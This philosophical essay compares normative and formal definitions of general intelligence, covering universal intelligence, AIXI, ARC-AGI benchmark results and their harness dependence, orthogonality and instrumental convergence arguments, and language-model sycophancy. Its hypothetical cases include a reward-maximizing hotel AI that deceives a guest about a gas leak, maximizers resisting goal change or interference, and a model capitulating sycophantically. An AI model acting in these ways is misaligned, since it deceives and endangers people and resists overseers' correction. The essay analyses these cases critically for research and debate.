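Wolfendale and Negarestani differ more in emphasis than in doctrine. Negarestani says the agent exists only through a shared space that belongs to no one in particular, and he allows an AGI to be a system of many agents. Suppose a hundred narrow programs together raised objections, answered them and revised their standards, although none could do so alone. Negarestani's account would allow this system to count as a single intelligence. Someone who starts from autonomy would also ask whose ends the system was setting and whether it could hold itself to them.

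### The Apperception Engine

The nearest thing to a working program in this tradition is the Apperception Engine, which covers only the early part of Kanzi's development. Richard Evans, a computer scientist at DeepMind, modelled it on Kant's account of apperception, the process by which a mind unifies its experience. He and his colleagues describe the program in "Making Sense of Sensory Input" (2021).

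The program receives a series of sensor readings and looks for a theory that explains them. A theory consists of some objects and properties, their starting state, rules for how they change, and constraints on which properties exclude each other. Suppose a light gives these readings:

on, on, off, on, on, off, on

No rule about the visible readings alone will do, because "on" is sometimes followed by "on" and sometimes by "off". The engine can explain the series by adding three hidden states:

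- A changes to B, B to C, and C back to A.
- The light is on in A and B, and off in C.

If the series starts in A, the seventh reading also belongs to A, so the next one will be "on". We can use the same theory to infer a missing or earlier reading.

Many theories fit any given short series, so Evans also requires a theory to be unified, as Kant thought experience must be. Relations have to connect all the objects. Every property has to exclude some other, as "on" excludes "off". The state at each moment has to satisfy the constraints and follow from the previous state by the rules. The engine selects the shortest theory that meets these conditions.

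The researchers tested the engine on grids of cells that change by fixed rules, rhythms and nursery tunes, problems that combine two senses, objects hidden behind other objects, and sequence puzzles from intelligence tests. It did better than the neural networks they compared it with. It solved about three quarters of the sequence puzzles, which they describe as human-level performance. It needed very little data, and people can read the theories it produces. In a second paper, Evans and colleagues joined the engine to a neural network so that it could start from raw images instead of readings already sorted into categories such as "on" and "off".

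The problems were small, and the networks in the comparison were much weaker than current ones. The results are good evidence that Kant's conditions help a program learn from a few examples, but they are little guide to how well the method would work on larger problems.

The engine's rules also belong to one agent. If a reading contradicts its theory, the engine can search for another theory, but nobody can challenge it to defend the first one, and it can't question its preference for short theories because Evans built that in. It has a grasp of time and something like Kanzi's relations between signs without having joined a community. This could be evidence that Negarestani put his stages in the wrong order. He could answer that "on" and "off" have meaning here only because the researchers who read the output supply it.

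### From a specification to a program

No one has built Kanzi, but Urbanomic, the book's publisher, has produced a Lego set, the *Toy Model AGI Playset*, that buyers can use to act out the thought experiments.

Critics can fairly object that Negarestani doesn't show engineers how to turn his stages into a program. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that he says little about deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. Negarestani grants that how to realise conceptual activity artificially is "still an open question". An essay in Glass Bead explains that he separates the question of which functions make up a mind from the engineering question of how a system could carry them out.

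Programmers also separate a specification from the program that meets it, and a specification can be valuable long before such a program exists. But programmers must be able to tell whether a program meets it. Anyone can check the result of "Put these numbers in ascending order", but "Be able to defend a claim against challenges" doesn't specify which challenges, how many, or who judges the defence. Ludics comes closest to a usable test because it defines exactly when an exchange converges, but a programmer would still have to translate each real conversation into moves and places. Until someone does this, the five stages are more useful for identifying what a given machine lacks than for building a better one.

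### The dispute with Nick Land

The British philosopher Nick Land, an influence on Negarestani, would reject the specification. Both value intelligence over any fixed picture of the human being. But Land thinks capitalism is already assembling an intelligence out of human activity. According to Mackay, Land thinks language, society and norms slow a process that Negarestani thinks they make possible. Land's view is a form of antihumanism, which gives human reason and agency no special place.

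Negarestani accuses Land of contradicting himself. If capitalism develops intelligence by its own momentum, it shouldn't matter what anyone does to help or hinder it, yet Land cares a great deal about what people do. A defender of Land can easily reply that a process can work through people's actions without anyone directing it, as prices emerge from millions of separate purchases. Someone who thinks a language will change whatever its speakers want can still prefer some changes and encourage them.

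Negarestani also argues that theorists who dismiss reason as a merely human concern end up copying trivial human features into their picture of a superior intelligence. For instance, someone might reject norms as parochial and then imagine a machine driven by rivalry and a desire for resources, both familiar from human history. Antihumanists risk this mistake but can avoid it. They can also make the same charge against Negarestani, since only one known species gives and asks for reasons.

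Negarestani's better argument is that intelligence needs a difference between fact and value. If the only measure of a process's intelligence is whether it grows and defeats its rivals, then whatever wins was the more intelligent, and no winner could have made a mistake. Regularism had the same result for rules, because it made whatever people are disposed to do correct. A defender of Land can accept that no winner could have made a mistake. He may reply that he is describing what will prevail, and that the outcome doesn't depend on whether anyone is entitled to call it a mistake.

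## Measures of intelligence compared with the normative definition

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) remark, when discussing tests for animals, that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if intelligence were measured by growing and outlasting rivals. Legg and Hutter also define intelligence by success, but they avoid this result by considering success in general rather than in any single case.

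Legg and Hutter give an example in which a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note if she says yes. After a dozen rounds she has noticed this and says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the first player knew.

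### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter make the optimization-based definition exact by having an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. For example, a player might guess how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keep the coins if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change her guess.

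They use rewards because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog, or to most machines. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it, just as a dog that only wants biscuits can learn many tricks. Their measure is:

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after any given history.
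- μ is an environment, described by how likely each observation and reward is after any given history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that pay a total reward of no more than 1. The program can include chance, such as a coin toss.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
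- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter weight the environments because there are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone taking an intelligence test might have to say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. This is the gerrymandering problem again, which Legg and Hutter settle by appealing to simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

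The measure gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level and could do nothing else. A much cruder program would score higher by keeping a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and taking that action nine times out of ten. This program would play terrible chess, but it could exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined, gets the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every environment consistent with its history so far, having initially treated simpler environments as more probable. It then predicts the possible results of each action and takes the one with the highest expected future reward. This is expected-utility theory with reward in place of utility. No computer could run AIXI exactly or calculate Υ, because no program can find the shortest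 program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

### A specialist beats a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns half the reward in each.

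| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.5 |

Υ(specialist) = 0.125 × 1 = 0.125

Υ(generalist) = (0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.00098) × 0.5 ≈ 0.079

The specialist wins because environment A has about 80% of the total weight. A specialist in C would have scored only 0.001. The example understates the generalist's score because it leaves out other environments where the generalist would also earn rewards. The generalist would overtake the specialist once the combined weight of those environments passed 0.25. But the example shows that the measure doesn't reward breadth as such, since doing well in many complicated environments can count for less than doing well in one simple one.

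The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language. On another machine, the shortest program for A might take 10 bits and the shortest for C 3 bits. The specialist's score would then fall to 0.001 without any change in the agent, while the generalist's would stay at 0.079.

Computer scientists can often ignore this choice, because a translation program of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so the lengths differ by at most a constant. But here the lengths are exponents, so the seven-bit change in A's program divides its weight by 128.

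Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that any behaviour a program could produce, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as the best possible agent under some reference machine. AIXI can also score close to the minimum if its designers build it with one reference machine and measure it with another.

Their proof uses a machine on which AIXI believes that departing from some fixed policy will very probably bring zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. Experience can't correct this belief, because AIXI never departs from the policy and so never finds out that nothing bad would have happened.

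Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. An attempt to define one using a stable average over all the machines that can simulate each other failed because no such average exists. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. A sensible choice of machine may still give sensible rankings, but the choice needs a justification that the formula can't provide.

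### Efficiency in learning

The computer scientist François Chollet thinks that measuring performance is the wrong approach, because designers can buy performance with enough built-in knowledge or practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, relative to three things:

- its priors, meaning what it has before it starts to learn
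- its experience, meaning the practice it gets
- the generalization difficulty of the tasks, meaning how far they differ from what it has met before

Chollet regards skill as only the output of intelligence. Suppose two women with the same prior knowledge learn a new card game to the same standard, one in an evening and the other in a year. They are equally skilled, but the first has shown more intelligence.

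His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy and that designers can't easily prepare a machine for. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the goal is and reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for each level:

score = (human's actions ÷ machine's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

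The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. The score is the square of the ratio of human to machine actions, so a machine that takes 100 actions where that person took 10 scores 1% rather than 10%. This penalises machines that proceed by trying every option.

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it remembers between moves. These results are all from 2026:

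| When | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old material | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard, which keeps notes the model chooses to make | 62.7% |
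| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, which also keeps its reasoning between requests | 99.9% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The latest leading results ARC Prize lists, all from November 2026, are 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing them with Astra's 62.7% requires knowing that the harness was the same.

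According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet thinks it is fair to use general settings that are open to every customer, but not harness software made for the benchmark. An earlier test supports his view. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew about and 0% on one they didn't.

These results refute any claim that current systems can't learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. They are weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the score counts actions during a game but not the training before it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an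 unusual way. The private test's creator thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Models released since then could also have been trained on similar games.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

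### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes people as its model more directly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests and puts broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and memory below a single general factor. Ten abilities each contribute up to 10% to the score, and a machine needs 100% to count as an AGI.

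Equal weights keep a machine from making up for poor memory with extraordinary mathematics, since no ability can add more than 10% to the total. But a machine with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would still score 90%, even though it would forget every customer by the next morning. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the marks in ways that penalise such gaps more heavily. The geometric mean, for instance, which multiplies the ten marks and takes the tenth root, would give this machine a score of zero.

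The profile avoids the reference-machine problem because its designers chose the abilities and weights openly, using what psychologists know about people. But this approach ties general intelligence to the human case, which Negarestani would call parochial.

### The same questions for each definition

| | Universal intelligence | Chollet | Hendrycks and colleagues | Normative definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
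| What does it assess? | Expected reward in all computable environments | Efficiency in learning new skills | Ten human cognitive abilities | Giving, asking for and responding to reasons |
| Who sets the standard? | Whoever chooses the reference machine, and the reward in each environment | The designers of the tasks | Psychologists and test designers | The participants in a discursive practice |
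| Must the system be able to contest it? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can one agent qualify alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not without learning to take both sides of an exchange |
| Does it come in degrees? | Yes, from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes, with AGI at 100% | Reasoners can be better or worse, but a thermometer isn't one at all |
| How can one test it? | Only by approximation | New puzzles and games | A set of ability tests | By questioning, with no agreed method of scoring |

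An agent in one of Legg and Hutter's environments could use its actions to object to the reward. Suppose an environment rewards the agent for every plant it pulls out of a flower bed, and the agent sends a message that the plants are rare orchids. If the message changes nothing, the agent has wasted a turn and its score falls, even if its objection is right.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the normative definition because the player has to discover the goal. But discovering what a game rewards is different from asking whether it should reward that. A player who worked out the goal and refused to pursue it would score nothing for the level. The people who run ARC Prize, not the machines, change the standards by replacing the tests with harder ones as machines improve. *A Matter of Time* (2026) raises a similar objection from biology. A machine can become skilled at a fixed benchmark without constructing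 the set of tasks or revising how it measures its own performance, whereas an animal has to learn while keeping itself alive. The paper therefore multiplies the skill gained per unit of resources used by a term for how well the system maintains itself. This would lower the score of a machine that learned well only while engineers looked after it, but it wouldn't require the machine to justify anything.

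Legg and Hutter have a good answer to the charge that their measure ignores reasoning. Its environments include every computable conversation, even those in which a judge rewards the agent for defending its claims well. An agent with a high enough score would therefore also argue well, and the normative definition would describe one part of universal intelligence.

However, the environments also include conversations in which the judge rewards flattery or bad arguments. An agent that flatters this judge receives as much reward as one that gives sound reasons to a judge who rewards them, and only the lengths of the programs that define the two conversations determine which counts for more. The measure therefore assesses how well an agent works out what the judge will reward. A student who does this may write excellent essays for a good teacher, but she would just as readily write bad ones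 for a teacher who rewarded them.

### High on one and low on the other

Suppose a company builds a close approximation of AIXI and rewards it for keeping a hotel full. Its universal intelligence is very high. A guest tells it that the boilers are leaking carbon monoxide and that it ought to close the hotel. The machine closes the hotel if it expects this to bring more bookings in the long run. Otherwise it tells her whatever will stop her from warning other guests. It can withdraw a claim when doing so increases its expected reward, but no argument could persuade it that full rooms aren't worth having.

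Wolfendale would therefore deny that AIXI is a general intelligence. Brandom might not, since AIXI could talk like a person whenever that brought it more reward, and so might pass the Turing test. AIXI clearly fails the normative definition's requirement that norms be open to revision, because it is defined as always maximizing reward. A trained system might meet this requirement, because its goal may differ from its reward, as the CoinRun agent's did.

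Conversely, a stroke might leave a retired magistrate slow and unable to form lasting memories. He can't learn a new game because he forgets the rules by the next day. In many simple environments he would earn less reward than the crude program with its table, and a machine with his profile of abilities would fall well short of 100%. But he can explain why he wants his younger daughter to inherit his house, hear his son say that his elder daughter cared for him for years, and agree that this changes what would be fair. On the normative definition he is fully a reasoner, even though he may need someone to write the decision down.

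### What each side leaves out

The magistrate's case also shows that the normative definition is a poor tool for measurement, because there is no agreed way to measure how well he reasons, compare him with a machine, or tell whether this year's machine reasons better than last year's. Two examiners could read the same transcript and disagree about whether a speaker had answered a challenge or avoided it, and the definition includes no procedure for settling the disagreement. It is possible to judge a person's reasons without a scale, as universities do when they examine doctoral candidates by questioning them. But those examiners share a training with the candidate and know roughly how people fail. They have much less reason to trust their judgement of a machine that may have learned from thousands of transcripts of such examinations.

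This objection is decisive for an engineer who has to judge whether a change to a model helped, and an ARC-AGI score is more useful to her than anything in Brandom's work. It is less damaging to the definition as an account of what reasoning is, since people could tell hot from cold before they had thermometers. Universal intelligence isn't a practical measure either, because nobody can compute it.

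The measures have the opposite fault, because they take the reward or the task as given and don't assess whether it was worth pursuing. The hotel machine would score just as highly if its reward were for guests' safety, provided it was equally good at earning rewards in general. Legg and Hutter intend this, because they want to compare agents with any goals. A measure of ability doesn't need to assess aims, so the objection succeeds only against someone who claims that such a measure covers everything general intelligence involves.

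People who use the measures still have to decide which reference machine is natural, which puzzles are fair and whether memory should count for a tenth of the score. Chollet and OpenAI gave reasons when they argued over harnesses, and he accepted that some of the company's settings were legitimate. The models they were discussing didn't need to take part in that argument to score highly.

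## What the choice of definition does to arguments about AI risk

A machine that is very good at reaching its goals but can't question them would not meet the normative definition. It is also the kind of machine that many writers on AI risk fear most. Their usual example is the paperclip maximizer, whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It becomes far more intelligent than humans and turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

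### The standard argument

The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. People can build machines that exceed human intelligence, and would then lose control of them.
2. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
3. Most final goals give an intelligent agent reason to gain resources and resist interference.

If all three are true, a machine that didn't hate people could still wipe them out because they stood in its way or because it could use the matter in their bodies.

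I. J. Good supported the first premise in 1965 by pointing out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis, because he pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. He claims only that other combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not that they are likely or easy to build.

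He calls the third premise the instrumental convergence thesis. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it has made them. It could still use more resources to check the count again and again. It would have no reason to stop unless checking interfered with another of its goals. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because a machine with a different goal would be less likely to make paperclips.

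### Two definitions that leave the goal open

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take sides, but says the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore highly intelligent.

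Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a number for the ability to get what one wants:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a factory's machines have 1,024 possible settings, and a program finds one that only three others equal or beat. Counting the program's choice, four settings are at least that good, so the program has exerted log₂(1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits of optimization power. If it had found the best setting, the figure would be 10 bits.

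"Good" here means good by the program's own preferences, so a program that preferred a ruined factory could score just as highly. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which rules out a system that can reach unlikely goals in only one area. One reader objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to the argument about risk, because a machine that took over every factory by outbidding its rivals would be as hard to stop as one that outwitted them.

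Both definitions make the second premise almost true by definition, because they measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever those goals are.

### The charge of equivocation

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the first two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They think each premise is true in its own sense, but the two can't be combined.

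They take the first premise to be about general intelligence of the kind people have, but more of it. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal.

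Using one sense of intelligence throughout doesn't fix the argument, in their view. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why she was doing it. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, but it threatens nobody because it processes nothing beyond the board.

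Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. To become a threat, a Go program would have to think more like the general. People who fear such a program imagine it realising that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that a machine could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

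But the line is principled, because the first two thoughts are about how to win and the third is about whether winning matters. The general who gives up a battle is still trying to win the war, and she can do that without asking whether the war is just. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence but, as Müller and Cannon themselves note, it has no way to revise its reward. AIXI is a theoretical agent, so this shows only that a very broad intelligence with a fixed goal isn't a contradiction.

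### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would need a standard to judge that goal by. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it will judge both options by how many paperclips they lead to, and will almost always keep the goal it has.

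Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find, unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the machine offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips as big as Mount Kebnekaise. The maximizer accepts because this leads to more paperclips, so even here it uses instrumental reasoning to change its final goal.

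He also holds that the Go machine can have ethical thoughts. It can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", it will conclude that killing everyone would not be bad. It may accept that killing everyone would be bad if the word means "reducing the total of pleasure minus suffering", but not care.

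Brandom would object to the first reading. A machine that talks to people can't decide for itself what their word "bad" means, any more than Karl could decide what "Prussian blue" means. But Häggström needs only the second reading, and Brandom's account allows it, since a speaker could explain very well why killing is wrong and still kill.

Häggström thinks the machine would reliably drop its goal only if three disputed claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and that anyone who knew them would act on them. He is sceptical, but he gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also admits that part of his case is circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the maximizer couldn't discover a worthier goal, Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been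 simply to maximize paperclips. This assumes that machines can have fixed final goals, which is part of the dispute.

Supporters of the standard argument therefore have to defend the first premise in its instrumental sense, by showing that a machine could understand the world well enough to escape human control without ever questioning its final goal. Critics have to attack the second premise by showing that a general intelligence would reflect on its goals, not only that it can, and that it would reach conclusions that protect people and act on them. The critics have the harder task, because the danger remains if any of these steps fails.

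### Negarestani on maximizers

Negarestani would agree with Müller and Cannon about what general intelligence includes. According to Moynihan, *Intelligence and Spirit* mentions paperclip maximizers and Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, on page 104. Negarestani argues that having a mind involves more than the drive to "amass as much reward as possible" (page 397) or "mere survival" (page 475). He says intelligence involves "making something better" (page 399).

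A paperclip maximizer also makes things better by its own measure, so the difference must lie in the measure. A person who collects stamps can come to think that she has wasted her evenings, and be right or wrong about it. The maximizer can be wrong about how many paperclips it has, or about the quickest way to make more. It can't discover that paperclips weren't worth making, because its only test of a goal is how many paperclips the goal leads to. It has a goal but can't ask what entitles it to that goal, so Negarestani wouldn't count it as a general intelligence.

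Häggström interprets the same contrast in the opposite way, suggesting that people may be flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want, while the maximizer knows exactly what it wants. On Negarestani's view, however, someone who discovers that she has wanted the wrong thing has learned something.

Moynihan traces the fear of maximizers to definitions like Bostrom's. If intelligence is only the power to bring things about, then a greater intelligence brings about more, and the definition doesn't distinguish a good result from a merely large one. This reasonably describes how Bostrom uses the word, but he chose that use deliberately, because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do. He warns that a system can be very powerful even if it doesn't meet demanding standards of rationality. Negarestani doesn't answer that warning. *Reza Negarestani’s Intelligence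 & Spirit* notes that he criticises most futurist writing (pages 104 to 109) but doesn't engage with arguments about AI alignment, the attempt to give machines goals that suit people.

### From "not sapient" to "not dangerous"

A paperclip maximizer could be dangerous without being sapient. The smallpox virus killed enormous numbers of people, though it couldn't make claims. Müller and Cannon grant that purely instrumental AI could cause "very significant damage", perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny only that such an AI would be a superintelligence.

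A follower of Negarestani could defend a more careful version of the inference. Doctors eradicated smallpox because they could share findings and correct each other, and the virus could do neither. Perhaps a machine could outwit all of humanity only if it did science, made agreements and understood objections. Such a machine would have to be sapient, and so could question its goal.

The first step of this defence is plausible, although a machine could do great harm without being able to outwit everyone. The second step is weaker. To do science or make agreements, a machine would have to work out which claims support which, and what people will accept as a reason. But it could do all this while pursuing a goal it never questioned, as the hotel machine does when it finds the right words to calm a guest. It could also question its goal and decide to keep it.

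### The argument with "capable optimizer"

The argument can also do without the word "intelligence". Suppose a capable optimizer is a machine that reaches its goals across many areas of the real world, and does so better than the people who might try to stop it. The premises become:

1. People can build a capable optimizer.
2. A capable optimizer can have more or less any final goal.
3. For most final goals, gaining resources and resisting interference would help a capable optimizer to reach them.

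The first premise no longer mentions losing control, because the definition of a capable optimizer already includes it, so only a claim about engineering remains. Müller and Cannon's point about the general still applies, since an optimizer in the open world has to work out what is relevant, and nobody can list this in advance. If Brandom were right that only a talker can ignore the things a talker has to ignore, a capable optimizer might have to be able to talk, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

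The second premise still holds as a claim about what is possible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. The strong version requires that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version requires only that there is some environment where they can be combined. The maximizer that gives up its goal under threat is a counterexample only to the strong version.

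Showing that a superintelligence could have hostile goals supports a modest conclusion. Cannon's post presenting his paper on the forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, words the conclusion as the claim that a superintelligence *might* have a goal at odds with human existence. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people who worry about AI often establish that hostile goals are possible and then argue as if they were likely. This is a good criticism, and replacing "intelligence" with "capable optimizer" doesn't answer it.

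*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the second premise altogether, arguing that intelligence evolved to serve the needs of living things and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Even if this is true of animals, it doesn't follow that a machine's values will suit people. Training shaped both the abilities and the goal of the CoinRun agent, but the agent still ran past the coin. To show that bad goals are likely, supporters of the argument need evidence of this kind about how machines learn.

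The third premise is now about what would help the optimizer, not what it has reason to do, since on Brandom's account it may have no reasons at all. The premise holds for many goals that concern lasting results in the world, but not for the robot that only twitches, and coherence arguments don't show that machines will have goals that concern lasting results. Bostrom adds that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do so or has rivals of equal power.

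The three premises depend on what engineers can build, which goals training produces and how far ahead the machines plan, so the optimizer's lack of sapience doesn't make any of them false.

### What the normative definition could still change

The normative definition matters more once people have to deal with a particular machine. The hotel manager can't argue the machine out of its goal, so she has to change its reward or switch it off. If the machine could revise its goals for reasons, she could also try to persuade it.

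But such a machine would be harder to predict. Bostrom says that one way to predict a superintelligent machine is to know that its designers have given it a stable goal, and this wouldn't work if the machine could argue itself out of the goal. The machine might also persuade the manager that she was wrong, and she would need a way to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one.

The definition also affects who can be held responsible. Müller and Cannon cite two standard conditions for holding someone responsible for an action. One concerns what the person should have known at the time, and the other requires them to be responsive to reasons for and against the action, including moral ones. If the boilers poison a guest, the hotel machine may meet the first condition, because the guest had warned it. It fails the second, because it considered her safety only for its effect on bookings.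 The responsibility then falls on the people who built and ran it. If a machine met both conditions, people could reasonably blame it too, but this wouldn't excuse a company that knowingly put it in charge of faulty boilers.

Finally, the two definitions suggest different answers to whether machines will gain better judgement as they get better at solving problems. Negarestani denies that adding problem-solving abilities produces the ability to judge ends, even though the normative definition counts that ability as part of general intelligence and so might suggest that a more intelligent machine will be wiser. If he is right, engineers could keep improving a machine's problem-solving without making it any better at telling which problems are worth solving. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for this, so Negarestani's account of the mind gives people more reason to worry about maximizers.

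If he is wrong and judgement does improve with problem-solving, it matters where the improvement leads. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, imagines a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine revises it. Every path through that space might end at the same point, or there might be a few end points, or very many. If there were only a few, designers would have to find out which are good for people and start the machine on a path towards one of those. Even a single end point might not be safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A machine that discovered this and acted on it would have reason to replace human brains with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

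## Whether language models give and ask for reasons

A machine must be able to make claims and respond to objections before anyone could argue it out of its goal. Large language models produce what look like claims on almost any subject, and they usually reply when someone objects. On Brandom's account, whether this amounts to giving reasons depends on what a model does with its claims afterwards and on how other speakers treat the model.

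### Five things to check

Suppose a woman is cooking for a guest who is allergic to nuts, and a language model tells her that the pesto in her cupboard is safe for him. Brandom's scorekeeping suggests five things she could check:

1. Drawing consequences: the model should be able to tell her that the guest can eat bread with the pesto on it.
2. Noticing incompatibilities: if she reads out the label and it lists cashews, the model should recognise that this conflicts with what it said.
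3. Defending a claim: if she asks how it knows that pesto is safe, it should give a relevant reason, and it shouldn't give way to a silly objection, such as that pesto is green.
4. Withdrawing a claim and staying bound by the withdrawal: if it takes back what it said, it should leave the pesto off the menu it writes an hour later.
5. Holding others to their claims: if she suggests an almond cake, it should remind her of what she said about the guest.

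Current models can often do all of this in a single conversation, but the third check is easy to misjudge. A model that backs down at every objection will also back down at good ones. In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models questions and then asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions it had answered correctly. That model is long out of date, but the result shows why a test needs bad objections as well as good ones.

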